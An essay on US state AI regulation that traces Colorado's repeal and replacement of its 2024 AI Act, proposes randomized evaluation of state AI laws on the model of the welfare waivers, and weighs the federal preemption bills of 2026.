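Colorado is the best-known case of a state reversing its position on an AI law. In May 2024, it passed SB 24-205, the country's first comprehensive AI law. The law covered "high-risk" systems, those involved in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of race, sex or another protected trait. The law also required risk management programs and yearly impact assessments, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

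Companies objected strongly, and Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the bill, also had reservations. Legislators postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, but did not pass a rewrite in their August 2025 special session. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the judge suspended enforcement before the law took effect.

By then a replacement was on its way. A task force convened by Polis spent six months on a new framework, and SB 26-189 adopted many of its recommendations, according to the Colorado House Democrats. Sponsors introduced the bill on May 1, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Nonpartisan staff had so little time that they called their cost estimate preliminary (Armstrong and Vivek, 2026, in *SB 26-189*).

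The new law repealed the 2024 Act before it had ever applied to anyone. Legislators replaced its broad rules against discrimination with narrower ones that focus on transparency, as MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* explains. The duty of reasonable care is gone. The new rules apply to technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" an important decision. From January 1, 2027:

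- Developers must tell deployers what the technology is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, and what its known limits are.
- Deployers must notify people when they use it, and explain its role within 30 days if the decision goes against them.
- People can ask to correct wrong personal data, and can ask for a human to review an unfavorable decision.

Someone who suspects discrimination can still sue under older laws, and SB 26-189 sets out how a court should divide fault between developer and deployer. The attorney general enforces the new duties but, until 2030, must first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected.

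As of early December 2026, no company has had to comply with either law. Attorney General Phil Weiser must adopt detailed rules by January 1. He published a draft in August and a revised one in October, then held a hearing on October 26. At the hearing, business groups objected to the short time to comply, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported, while EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

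Weiser's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replied that such a statement doesn't bind anyone later (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). This matters because voters elected a new attorney general, Jena Griswold, in November (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*).

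It is less clear whether the xAI case still affects enforcement. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended, but xAI had challenged the 2024 law. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives January 1 as the start date and mentions no suspension. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still told privacy professionals in *A view from DC* to expect the law to take effect on January 1.

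### What a law that never took effect can teach

Other states can learn a fair amount about drafting from Colorado. In his August draft, Weiser had to spell out when software "materially influences" a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as "meaningful human review." A legislature writing a similar bill now knows to define these terms or give someone the power to do so. Defining "materially influences" is especially important, since New York City's hiring law had a similar threshold and left employers to decide whether they met it.

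They can learn less about cost, because no company ever had to comply with the 2024 Act, though companies predicted it would be expensive. Crenshaw complains that Weiser's office hasn't estimated the cost of the new rules either. The political lesson is clearer, since a broad duty to prevent discrimination attracted enough opposition to defeat it in a state where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers.

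Colorado's experience doesn't show whether the 2024 Act would have reduced discrimination. Some companies may have checked their software for bias in preparation, but the duties that would have created a record of this never took effect.

Legislators elsewhere may still take the repeal as a sign that the policy failed. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a duty of care reduces discrimination. If Colorado would have been equally likely to repeal the duty whether or not it worked, her estimate should stay at 50 percent. But companies might fight harder against a rule that would change what they do. If that makes the chance of repeal 80 percent for a duty that works and 60 percent for one that doesn't, the repeal should raise her estimate to 57 percent.

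### Why the laws became narrower

Other states have also moved away from broad laws. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. States passed narrower rules instead. Connecticut, under Democrats, and Nebraska, under Republicans, both restricted the use of AI to adjust prices. Connecticut also required employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs, according to Mills. Of the fourteen states with new companion-chatbot laws, Democrats fully controlled six and Republicans eight.

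Perhaps the states were learning from arguments about laws rather than from the laws' effects. A legislator can see that nobody agrees on what a definition means without waiting for five years of data. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) interprets SB 26-189 this way. Colorado convened several task forces before passing the bill (Vivek, 2026, *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence*), and almost every legislator voted for it. The clause on dividing fault between developers and deployers also looks like the work of people who had thought about a practical problem.

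Federal pressure is one rival explanation. President Trump's December 2025 order exempted child safety, which may have steered legislators toward chatbots. The administration was still citing Colorado's law in July 2026, after its repeal (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). But the order can't have started Colorado's retreat, because legislators had postponed the law and tried to rewrite it months earlier. The governor's task force also seems to have begun work before the order, and well before xAI sued. The lawsuit may have sped up the bill's passage, but the June 30 deadline would have too.

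Federal pressure began before the order. Republican senators proposed a moratorium on state AI laws earlier in 2025. The Senate rejected it, but a state legislator could reasonably have expected another attempt.

Lobbying explains the content of the new law better. If bad drafting had been the only problem, Colorado could have clarified the duty of reasonable care and kept it. Legislators dropped it instead, which suggests that companies objected to the duty itself as well as its wording. The task force may have decided that no wording would work. But legislators have long narrowed bills to get votes, and Idaho's made much the same trade in 2019, before any of this federal pressure, when they gave up proof of fairness and kept transparency.

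The three explanations also overlap. A company that wants to avoid a duty has a reason to find real flaws in it, and legislators who fix those flaws have learned from its lobbying. Colorado's legislators probably learned how to write a clearer law, but they had no evidence that a transparency law would protect people as well as the one they repealed.

The chatbot laws may eventually provide better evidence because they differ. Brennen found that bills with Republican support were more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight. Researchers could compare laws with and without these requirements, but they would have to separate their effects from other differences between Republican and Democratic states.

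## How to make state trials informative and divide authority with Congress

Colorado's legislators rewrote their AI law without any results to consult. States that changed their welfare programs in the 1980s and 1990s usually had to measure the results, because the federal government allowed the changes only on that condition.

### The welfare waivers

Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main cash welfare program, ran under federal rules, and the federal government paid at least half of its cost. Since 1962, federal officials had been able to waive some of those rules for states that wanted to experiment. From 1987, the Reagan administration required that the changes cost the federal government no more than the old program would have. Nobody could know what the old program would have cost unless some families stayed on it, so officials pressed states to assign families randomly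 to the old or new rules. They then used spending on the families under the old rules to calculate what the federal government owed. Judith Gueron, an evaluator, and Howard Rolston, a federal official, describe this history in *Fighting for Reliable Evidence* (2013). Random assignment continued through two changes of president because it settled the argument over how much the federal government should pay.

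Gueron's organization, the nonprofit MDRC, had already run randomized studies of work programs in several states in the early 1980s. The studies found modest gains in employment and earnings, and Congress drew on their results in the Family Support Act of 1988, which required states to run work and training programs.

The best-known result came from California's GAIN program, which MDRC tested in the same way, randomly assigning about 33,000 people in six counties. Over three years, single parents in the program earned 22 percent more than the control group and received 6 percent less in welfare payments. In Riverside County, which pushed people to take a job quickly, the figures were 49 percent and 15 percent.

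Riverside's results couldn't show that finding people work was better than educating them, though many politicians took them as proof. The study assigned people by lot within each county, but the counties chose their own approaches, and Riverside also had different managers and a different labor market. The economists Hotz, Imbens and Klerman later followed the same people for nine years and found that Riverside's lead over counties that emphasized training faded.

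Minnesota avoided this problem in a trial that began in 1994. One group stayed on the old rules. Another could keep more of its benefits after finding work, and a third got the same incentive but had to use employment services. For long-term recipients, the incentive alone mainly increased part-time work, while adding the requirement increased full-time work and earnings.

The trials had much less influence on the 1996 reform, which ended the federal guarantee of cash assistance and set a five-year limit on federal benefits. Their results supported the reform's emphasis on work, but tests of time limits had barely begun. Florida started testing a two-year limit by random assignment in one county in 1994, and the final report came out in 2000. New Jersey stopped raising benefits when a family on welfare had another baby, and more than a dozen states copied the rule before its evaluation was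 finished. The evaluation's results were hard to interpret, partly because many families in the control group thought the new rule applied to them.

The 1996 law also gave states fixed grants and let them make most changes without a waiver, so they no longer had to evaluate those changes in return for permission. The number of people on welfare fell by more than half within five years, during an economic boom and after a large increase in tax credits for low-paid workers. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall the reform caused.

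### Writing the evaluation into the law

By August 1996, the Clinton administration had approved waivers in 43 states, so requiring evaluation didn't stop states from experimenting. AI laws could include the same kind of requirement, with the features in this table. Each would have prevented a failure in an earlier trial or example.

| Feature | Failure it repairs |
|---|---|
| Records that begin at least a year before the law | Nobody recorded whom New York City employers hired before the city's hiring law took effect |
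| The same definition of an incident in every state | A law that improves reporting can seem to have increased the harm |
| Staggered start dates, set by lot | Every state now has a breach notification law, so none is left for comparison |
| One change at a time, or a separate group for each change | If a law requires both an audit and a notice, nobody can tell which one helped |
| A review date and published results | Cities adopted designs that had seemed to fail almost as often as ones that had seemed to work |

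States with different laws can still measure results the same way. Insurance regulators already write model rules together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which could set a single definition of a wrongful denial for all states. Iowa and Washington could then compare the results of their different laws.

Staggered start dates let a state create its own comparison group. It could draw lots to decide which half of its insurers must follow a new rule in January and which half get another year. This works only if the state has enough insurers, and a large number of claims per insurer doesn't make up for having too few. Twelve insurers can be split into two equal groups in 924 ways, but four can be split in only six. With four, even a rule that had no effect would produce the most favorable possible result one time in six. A state with few insurers should instead assign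 patients or claims by lot, if each insurer can apply the rule to some and not others.

The agency should have the power to act on the trial's results at the review date. The cities were much more likely to adopt a design when it only changed something they already did. A statute could use this inertia by letting the agency make the more successful version standard without another vote. Legislators would still need to decide questions the trial couldn't settle, such as whether fewer mistakes are worth slower decisions.

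### A trial of notice and appeal rights

Benefit decisions suit this approach because a state agency controls the whole process. Suppose a state uses software to help decide food assistance applications and refuses 8,000 applicants a year. Federal rules already entitle each of them to a written notice and a fair hearing, which the trial can't take away. The trial would test two additions: a plainer notice that lists the facts the software relied on, and a caseworker review within ten days for anyone who asks.

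The state assigns the 8,000 by lot to four groups:

| | Usual appeal only | Usual appeal, plus quick review on request |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual notice** | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| **Plainer notice** | 2,000 | 2,000 |

This shows what each addition does alone and whether they work better together. Before starting, the agency would spend a year recording refusals, appeals and reversals under the existing process. It would also publish its plan, including which outcome matters most, so that nobody could later emphasize whichever outcome looked best.

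The main outcome would be the share of refusals that the state corrects within 60 days. Suppose it currently corrects 3 percent, and the plainer notice raises that to 4.5 percent. With 4,000 people receiving each notice, the gap would be about 3.5 standard errors. The agency would also measure:

- how many people appeal, and how many of those appeals fail
- how long wrongly refused families wait for their first payment
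- how many staff hours each version takes
- whether people with disabilities or limited English benefit as much as others

Corrections alone wouldn't show how many mistakes remain, since most people never appeal. After the 60 days, senior staff would recheck 1,600 randomly chosen refusals without knowing which group each came from. At half an hour per file, this would take 800 hours. If about 15 percent of refusals were wrong, the recheck would estimate that rate to within roughly 2 percentage points. The state would pay each wrongly refused family what it was owed since the date it applied. Some families would have waited two months for the mistake to be found, but without the trial nobody would have rechecked their files.

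This trial does well on all four tests, although an eviction during the wait would be hard to undo. Its main weakness is that caseworkers might take more care with every applicant if they know somebody may check their decisions. That would help applicants but make the two additions look less useful than they are.

### AI sandboxes in Utah and Texas

Utah's 2024 AI law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign agreements that relax particular rules for a company for an initial year. The office signed its first agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The agreement reduced the penalties the company could face if the chatbot's responses amounted to therapy, which only licensed people may provide.

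In January 2026, Utah announced a bolder agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, which is a sensible precaution. But even if they found no mistakes in those 250, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2 percent (by the standard approximation, 3 ÷ 250). At that rate, 10,000 further renewals would include about 120 mistakes.

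Doctronic had already reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent care cases. But that result doesn't measure how well the system renews prescriptions or whether patients get better. Utah would learn more from its trial if it randomly assigned patients who wanted a renewal to the AI system or the usual process. It could then compare missed doses, hospital visits and harmful drug combinations between the two groups.

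Utah's legislature passed disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots in 2025, after the state's office had studied the technology. ElizaChat's sandbox agreement was only months old at the time, so the advice the office had gathered from therapists, companies and researchers probably shaped the law far more than any trial result. Specialists on staff can therefore help a legislature whether or not the trials they supervise produce useful results.

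There is less to learn from Texas so far. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and lets companies test products for up to 36 months with some state rules waived, though not the law's own bans on harmful uses of AI. Participants must report quarterly on performance, risks and user feedback. A full-length test that started on the first day would end in January 2029, which is a long time given how fast AI changes.

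Sandboxes also tend to attract companies that expect to do well, because a firm with a careless product has good reason to avoid a regulator's scrutiny. Results from volunteers may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the state repealed the rule for everyone. A sandbox can show that a careful company can operate safely without a rule, but the rule may exist to restrain careless ones.

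### Who volunteers to be tested

A central government can choose test sites instead of relying on volunteers, but the sites it chooses may also be unrepresentative. China has for decades tried policies in selected places before applying them nationally. Shaoda Wang and David Yang's *Policy Experimentation in China* examines 633 such trials from 1980 to 2020. In more than 80 percent of them, the test sites were richer than the rest of the country. Local officials hoping for promotion also put extra money and effort into making the trials succeed. Central officials didn't fully allow for the sites' wealth or the extra effort when they judged the results, so policies often did less well elsewhere.

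China's AI pilot zones began in Beijing and Shanghai, which are not typical either. A central government could choose sites at random, but its officials may prefer places where the policy is likely to look good.

The welfare waivers had the opposite arrangement. States volunteered, so they weren't typical, but random assignment within each state still gave a fair estimate of the waiver's effects there. This is probably the better compromise for AI rules, because a reliable result from Iowa's insurers is more useful to Nebraska than a flattering one from a specially chosen site.

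### Four ways to divide authority

Congress affects which trials are possible by deciding which laws states may pass. It has four main options:

| Arrangement | What states can still try | What nobody can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws | Almost nothing aimed specifically at AI | Whether any state rule would help |
| Federal minimum | Stricter rules | Whether a looser rule would work as well |
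| Federal maximum | Looser rules, if Congress allows them | Whether a stricter rule would work better |
| Federal rules on developing models, state rules on using them | Rules for deployers and users | Whether state rules for developers would help |

Congress came closest to a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. Senators cut the ban to five years, exempted laws that apply to all technologies, and tied it to federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, called the ban unprecedented because it would have displaced so many laws without replacing them.

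Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that Congress should preempt narrow kinds of state law one at a time, after deciding what federal policy will replace them. The country divided authority over earlier technologies in the same gradual way. Cities first regulated electricity, when power stations had to be within a few miles of their customers. States began taking over in 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal control in 1935, after courts struck down state attempts to regulate interstate sales. Bullock thinks nobody could have worked out that division in the 1880s. He cites research from the Carnegie Endowment that also concluded Congress doesn't have to settle the whole division at once.

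His best example is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left alone their laws on airport zoning, lost luggage and much else. This division is roughly the one the containment tests would suggest. A state that set its own fares would have affected travelers well beyond its borders, while a zoning rule near an airport mostly affects the people who live there.

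A federal maximum makes more sense when the federal rules are thorough. States can't set requirements for medical devices that differ from federal ones, but the Food and Drug Administration has a large and detailed system for regulating those devices. Congress hasn't created a comparable system for AI.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute would allow less variation among states than Bullock would. He wants Congress to preempt state rules on both the most capable models and bias audits. His case is good for the models but weaker for the audits. An audit rule can affect other states too, but the harm from biased hiring software falls on applicants for particular jobs, the vendor can correct the software, and states have long enforced discrimination law.

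### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would treat state laws on AI development differently from state laws on AI use. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." States could still regulate how people offer and use AI after its release, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. The ban would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

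In exchange, developers of frontier models would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds these duties very similar to the states'. One important improvement is that developers would have to report certain incidents even if nobody had been hurt, whereas most of the incident categories in California's SB 53 apply only if someone has been.

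The line between development and use is hard to draw. If a state barred chatbots from romantic conversations with children, a company might comply by adding a filter, which changes how it offers the product, or by retraining the model, which is development. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a law does in practice. If companies could realistically comply only by changing how they develop a model, the draft would probably preempt the law, even if the law mentioned only use.

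He bases this on similar cases. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way that a federal law prohibited. If the Court had upheld the ban, a state could have imposed any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed.

Bullock's reading would make the draft follow the third test fairly closely. A company that can comply by adding a filter can usually add it in one state, while a company that has to retrain its main model will probably change it everywhere. The match isn't exact, because the draft also counts fine-tuning as development, and a company could fine-tune a separate version for a large state. The draft also takes no account of the other three tests. Those matter for several of the laws it might have displaced:

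| State law | Would the draft preempt it? | What the country would lose as a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes, according to Trahan's office | Little on preventing disasters, more on which reports and audits are useful |
| California's rule that developers summarize their training data | Yes, according to Trahan's office | Little, since anyone can read the summaries and judge them |
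| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Almost certainly, according to Bullock | A good trial of notices and human review, if the whole law fell |
| Child safety rules for chatbots | Uncertain | Comparisons between states with different age checks, if companies keep separate versions |

Colorado's case is less clear than Bullock suggests. The law requires deployers, the companies that use the technology, to provide notices and human reviews, and the draft appears to protect those requirements. A court might strike down only the duties on developers. But deployers need information from developers to explain a decision, so even that ruling could make the rest of the law harder to comply with.

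The draft's opponents mostly worried about future laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop states from dealing with new harms. Bullock agreed that the laws states might pass from 2027 to 2029 mattered more than the existing ones. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups.

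The three-year limit alone wouldn't have made the ban an experiment, because Congress would have had to decide whether to renew it without any state that had kept its own rules for comparison. The auditing requirement would have expired at the same time, just when its results might have helped Congress decide. In Callander and Harstad's model, states try policies first and the national government then picks a winner, while the draft would have imposed a national policy first and let states try alternatives afterward.

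Bullock judged the draft harmful on balance, though he thought it contained the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. He wants the federal government to build expertise early, because it can't hire specialists and write workable rules in the middle of an emergency. Illinois's law shows the difficulty for states, since it requires auditors to follow accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency with the power to license auditors could prevent this if its leaders were willing.

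Bullock also gave an example of what happens without a statute. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Whether or not the danger justified this, officials had to improvise with powers that Congress had written for other purposes.

### The House plans of late 2026

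Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in seven weeks. The new version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding their own rules in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. It would keep state laws that protect minors or regulate how people use AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Colorado's notices and most chatbot laws would be much safer from preemption.

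The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order could last 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days, or longer if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could challenge the restriction at a hearing and in court. A state could not usefully test this power, because even in Nevada, almost nobody would be protected by withdrawing a dangerous model from that state alone.

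Bullock changed his mind and called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought it was worth trying to pass because independent evaluation would quickly give the government more expertise and show it what developers do inside their companies. Both comments come from *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It also includes one serious reservation, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready. The bill would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If preemption started at once, developers might have no enforceable standard for audits until the rules were finished.

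The narrower bill would preempt state rules on reports and audits, even though this is the part of frontier regulation where states can learn fastest, as California did from the Hugging Face attack. A federal agency could learn the same lessons, and the bill's definition of an incident already covers stolen weights whether or not anyone is hurt. But if the federal definition had some other gap, no state could require reports of the incidents it left out.

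A federal minimum would avoid that. In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports but let states go further. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling," and Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow.

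By the four tests, letting states go beyond a federal minimum is a poor way to run experiments on frontier models, since developers would probably follow a stricter California rule nationwide. The better argument for letting them do so is that it guards against a weak federal rule or an agency that doesn't enforce it. Whether that justifies the burden on developers depends on what the state adds. An extra report to New York takes a developer little work and might reveal something federal officials missed. A state power to block a release would be a much greater burden, and it would let the people of one state decide for everyone.

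Congress could let states demand more information from frontier developers while reserving decisions about halting a model for the federal government. Developers would still complain about duplicate paperwork, and they would have a point. California and New York have partly addressed this by letting developers use an approved federal reporting standard instead of the state's own.

None of these plans is close to becoming law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, the day its sponsors introduced it, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could veto a bill that keeps stronger state laws, and he asked for the opposite in his December 2025 order.

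### Trading exemptions for evidence

The welfare waivers worked because states needed federal permission. They don't need permission to pass an AI law, so at present Congress would have to pay for good evaluations. It could offer grants to states that meet its conditions, such as collecting data in advance and publishing the results. The grants would also reduce free-riding.

If Congress preempts some state laws, it could exempt states that agree to test their alternatives. The Great American AI Act's preemption section contained no such offer. Suppose Congress set a national rule for notices about automated hiring decisions. A state that wanted to try a different notice could apply for a three-year exemption if it randomly assigned employers or applicants to the two versions and an independent evaluator published the results. Companies would face fewer variations than they do now, and each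 remaining variation would be part of a test.

An administration that disliked state AI laws could reject every application for an exemption, or approve only those from friendly governors. Congress could limit this by requiring approval whenever a proposal met written conditions, and by letting states appeal rejections in court. It should also limit exemptions to harms that stay mostly within the state and that people can correct. Nobody can randomly assign half the country to a safer frontier model, and a state that wants stricter rules for frontier models shouldn't have to present them as an experiment.
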